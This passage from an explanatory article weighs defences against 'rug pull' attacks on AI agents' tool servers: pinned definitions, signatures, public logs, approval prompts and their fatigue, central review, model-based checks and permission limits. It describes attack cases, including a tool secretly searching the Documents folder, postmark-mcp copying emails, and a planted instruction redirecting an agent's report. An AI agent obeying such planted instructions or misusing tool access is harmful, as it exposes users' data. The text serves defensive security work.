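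None of these works describes a public log of tool definitions that is already running. A small scanner called mcphound offers a related public database, with risk pages and a change history for each server, according to PyPI's *mcphound* page. Such a database can help people investigate a server, but they have to trust its maintainer unless outsiders can check that nobody has removed or rewritten entries.

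### The cost of another question

These repairs assume that someone will read and judge a changed definition. Trail of Bits concedes that this limits its own program. Some servers change often, for example because the vendor updates them whenever a large underlying service changes. The company expects that "alert fatigue will take its toll" and that users may miss signs of an attack or stop using the controls.

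ETDI could make this worse, since even correcting a spelling mistake requires a new version, which every user is then asked to approve. SchemaCaps prompts users about fewer changes, but Ameur and colleagues write that the number remaining would "still invite rubber-stamping". They haven't measured how many of those prompts users would find unnecessary.

For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends that security engineers review changes centrally. Suppose 200 employees use the same ten servers, and each server changes three times a month. If employees review their own tools, they do 6,000 reviews a month. A central team does 30, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each. The team has time to read carefully and call the vendor, but if it approves a harmful change, the change reaches all 200 people.

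The lockfile DataStax describes fits this arrangement because developers review changes to it along with their code. An automatic check fails on any mismatch, and developers are instructed to investigate an unexpected change before trusting it. This adds little work for a team that already reviews code, but it doesn't help someone who uses an agent alone.

A language model could do some of the reading for the user. Trail of Bits' program can ask a separate model to assess a changed definition and to scan what tools return. The program withholds any result the model flags until the user reviews it, so each false alarm adds to the user's work. Models may not be reliable judges either. Metere cites tests by AlgoVoi in which models with permissive instructions completely failed to notice that a server had changed its schema during a session.

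### Limiting what an approved tool can do

Pins, signatures and logs help people decide whether to keep trusting a tool. Limiting what the tool can access protects them even if they decide wrongly. If the user's operating system enforced the wallpaper tool's permissions, a search of the Documents folder would fail even if nobody noticed the new code. The limit works equally well against a dishonest operator, an intruder and an honest mistake.

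Some systems already work this way. Ameur and colleagues cite AgentBound, which confines each tool server to a list of permissions, and Progent, which controls what an agent may do. Progent automatically applies rule changes that only remove permissions and asks for approval when a change adds any, much as browsers do with extensions.

Bhatt and colleagues propose a finer limit. Before each call, a separate program decides whether to permit it based on the tool's identity, the action, the file or service involved, and circumstances such as the time and the user's department. The program can also restrict which tools may call one another and how often, for example to stop a tool with few permissions from using one with many.

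Bhatt and colleagues would allow this check to run in either the tool server or the client, and they acknowledge that somebody would have to certify or audit both to be sure that neither skips it. In a rug pull, the attacker controls the server and could remove the check, so only a limit that the user's client, operating system or company enforces can protect against that attacker.

Somebody has to choose the limits, usually at first contact, when they know least about the tool. If the limits are too tight, the tool fails, and users may respond by allowing everything. A tool can also misuse the access it needs. The postmark-mcp program had to handle every email to send it, and it sent hidden copies through the same email service as the real messages. Restricting the program to that service would not have stopped the copies, though restricting recipients might have.

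With a remote server, the client can't restrict the operator's code, but it can restrict what the agent sends. SchemaCaps lets a user set rules on the values in a call, such as requiring a reporting tool to send only to the team's addresses. If a planted instruction tells the agent to forward a report elsewhere, the client refuses the call, even if the tool's new definition would accept the address. The operator still receives every report the agent sends legitimately and can copy it.
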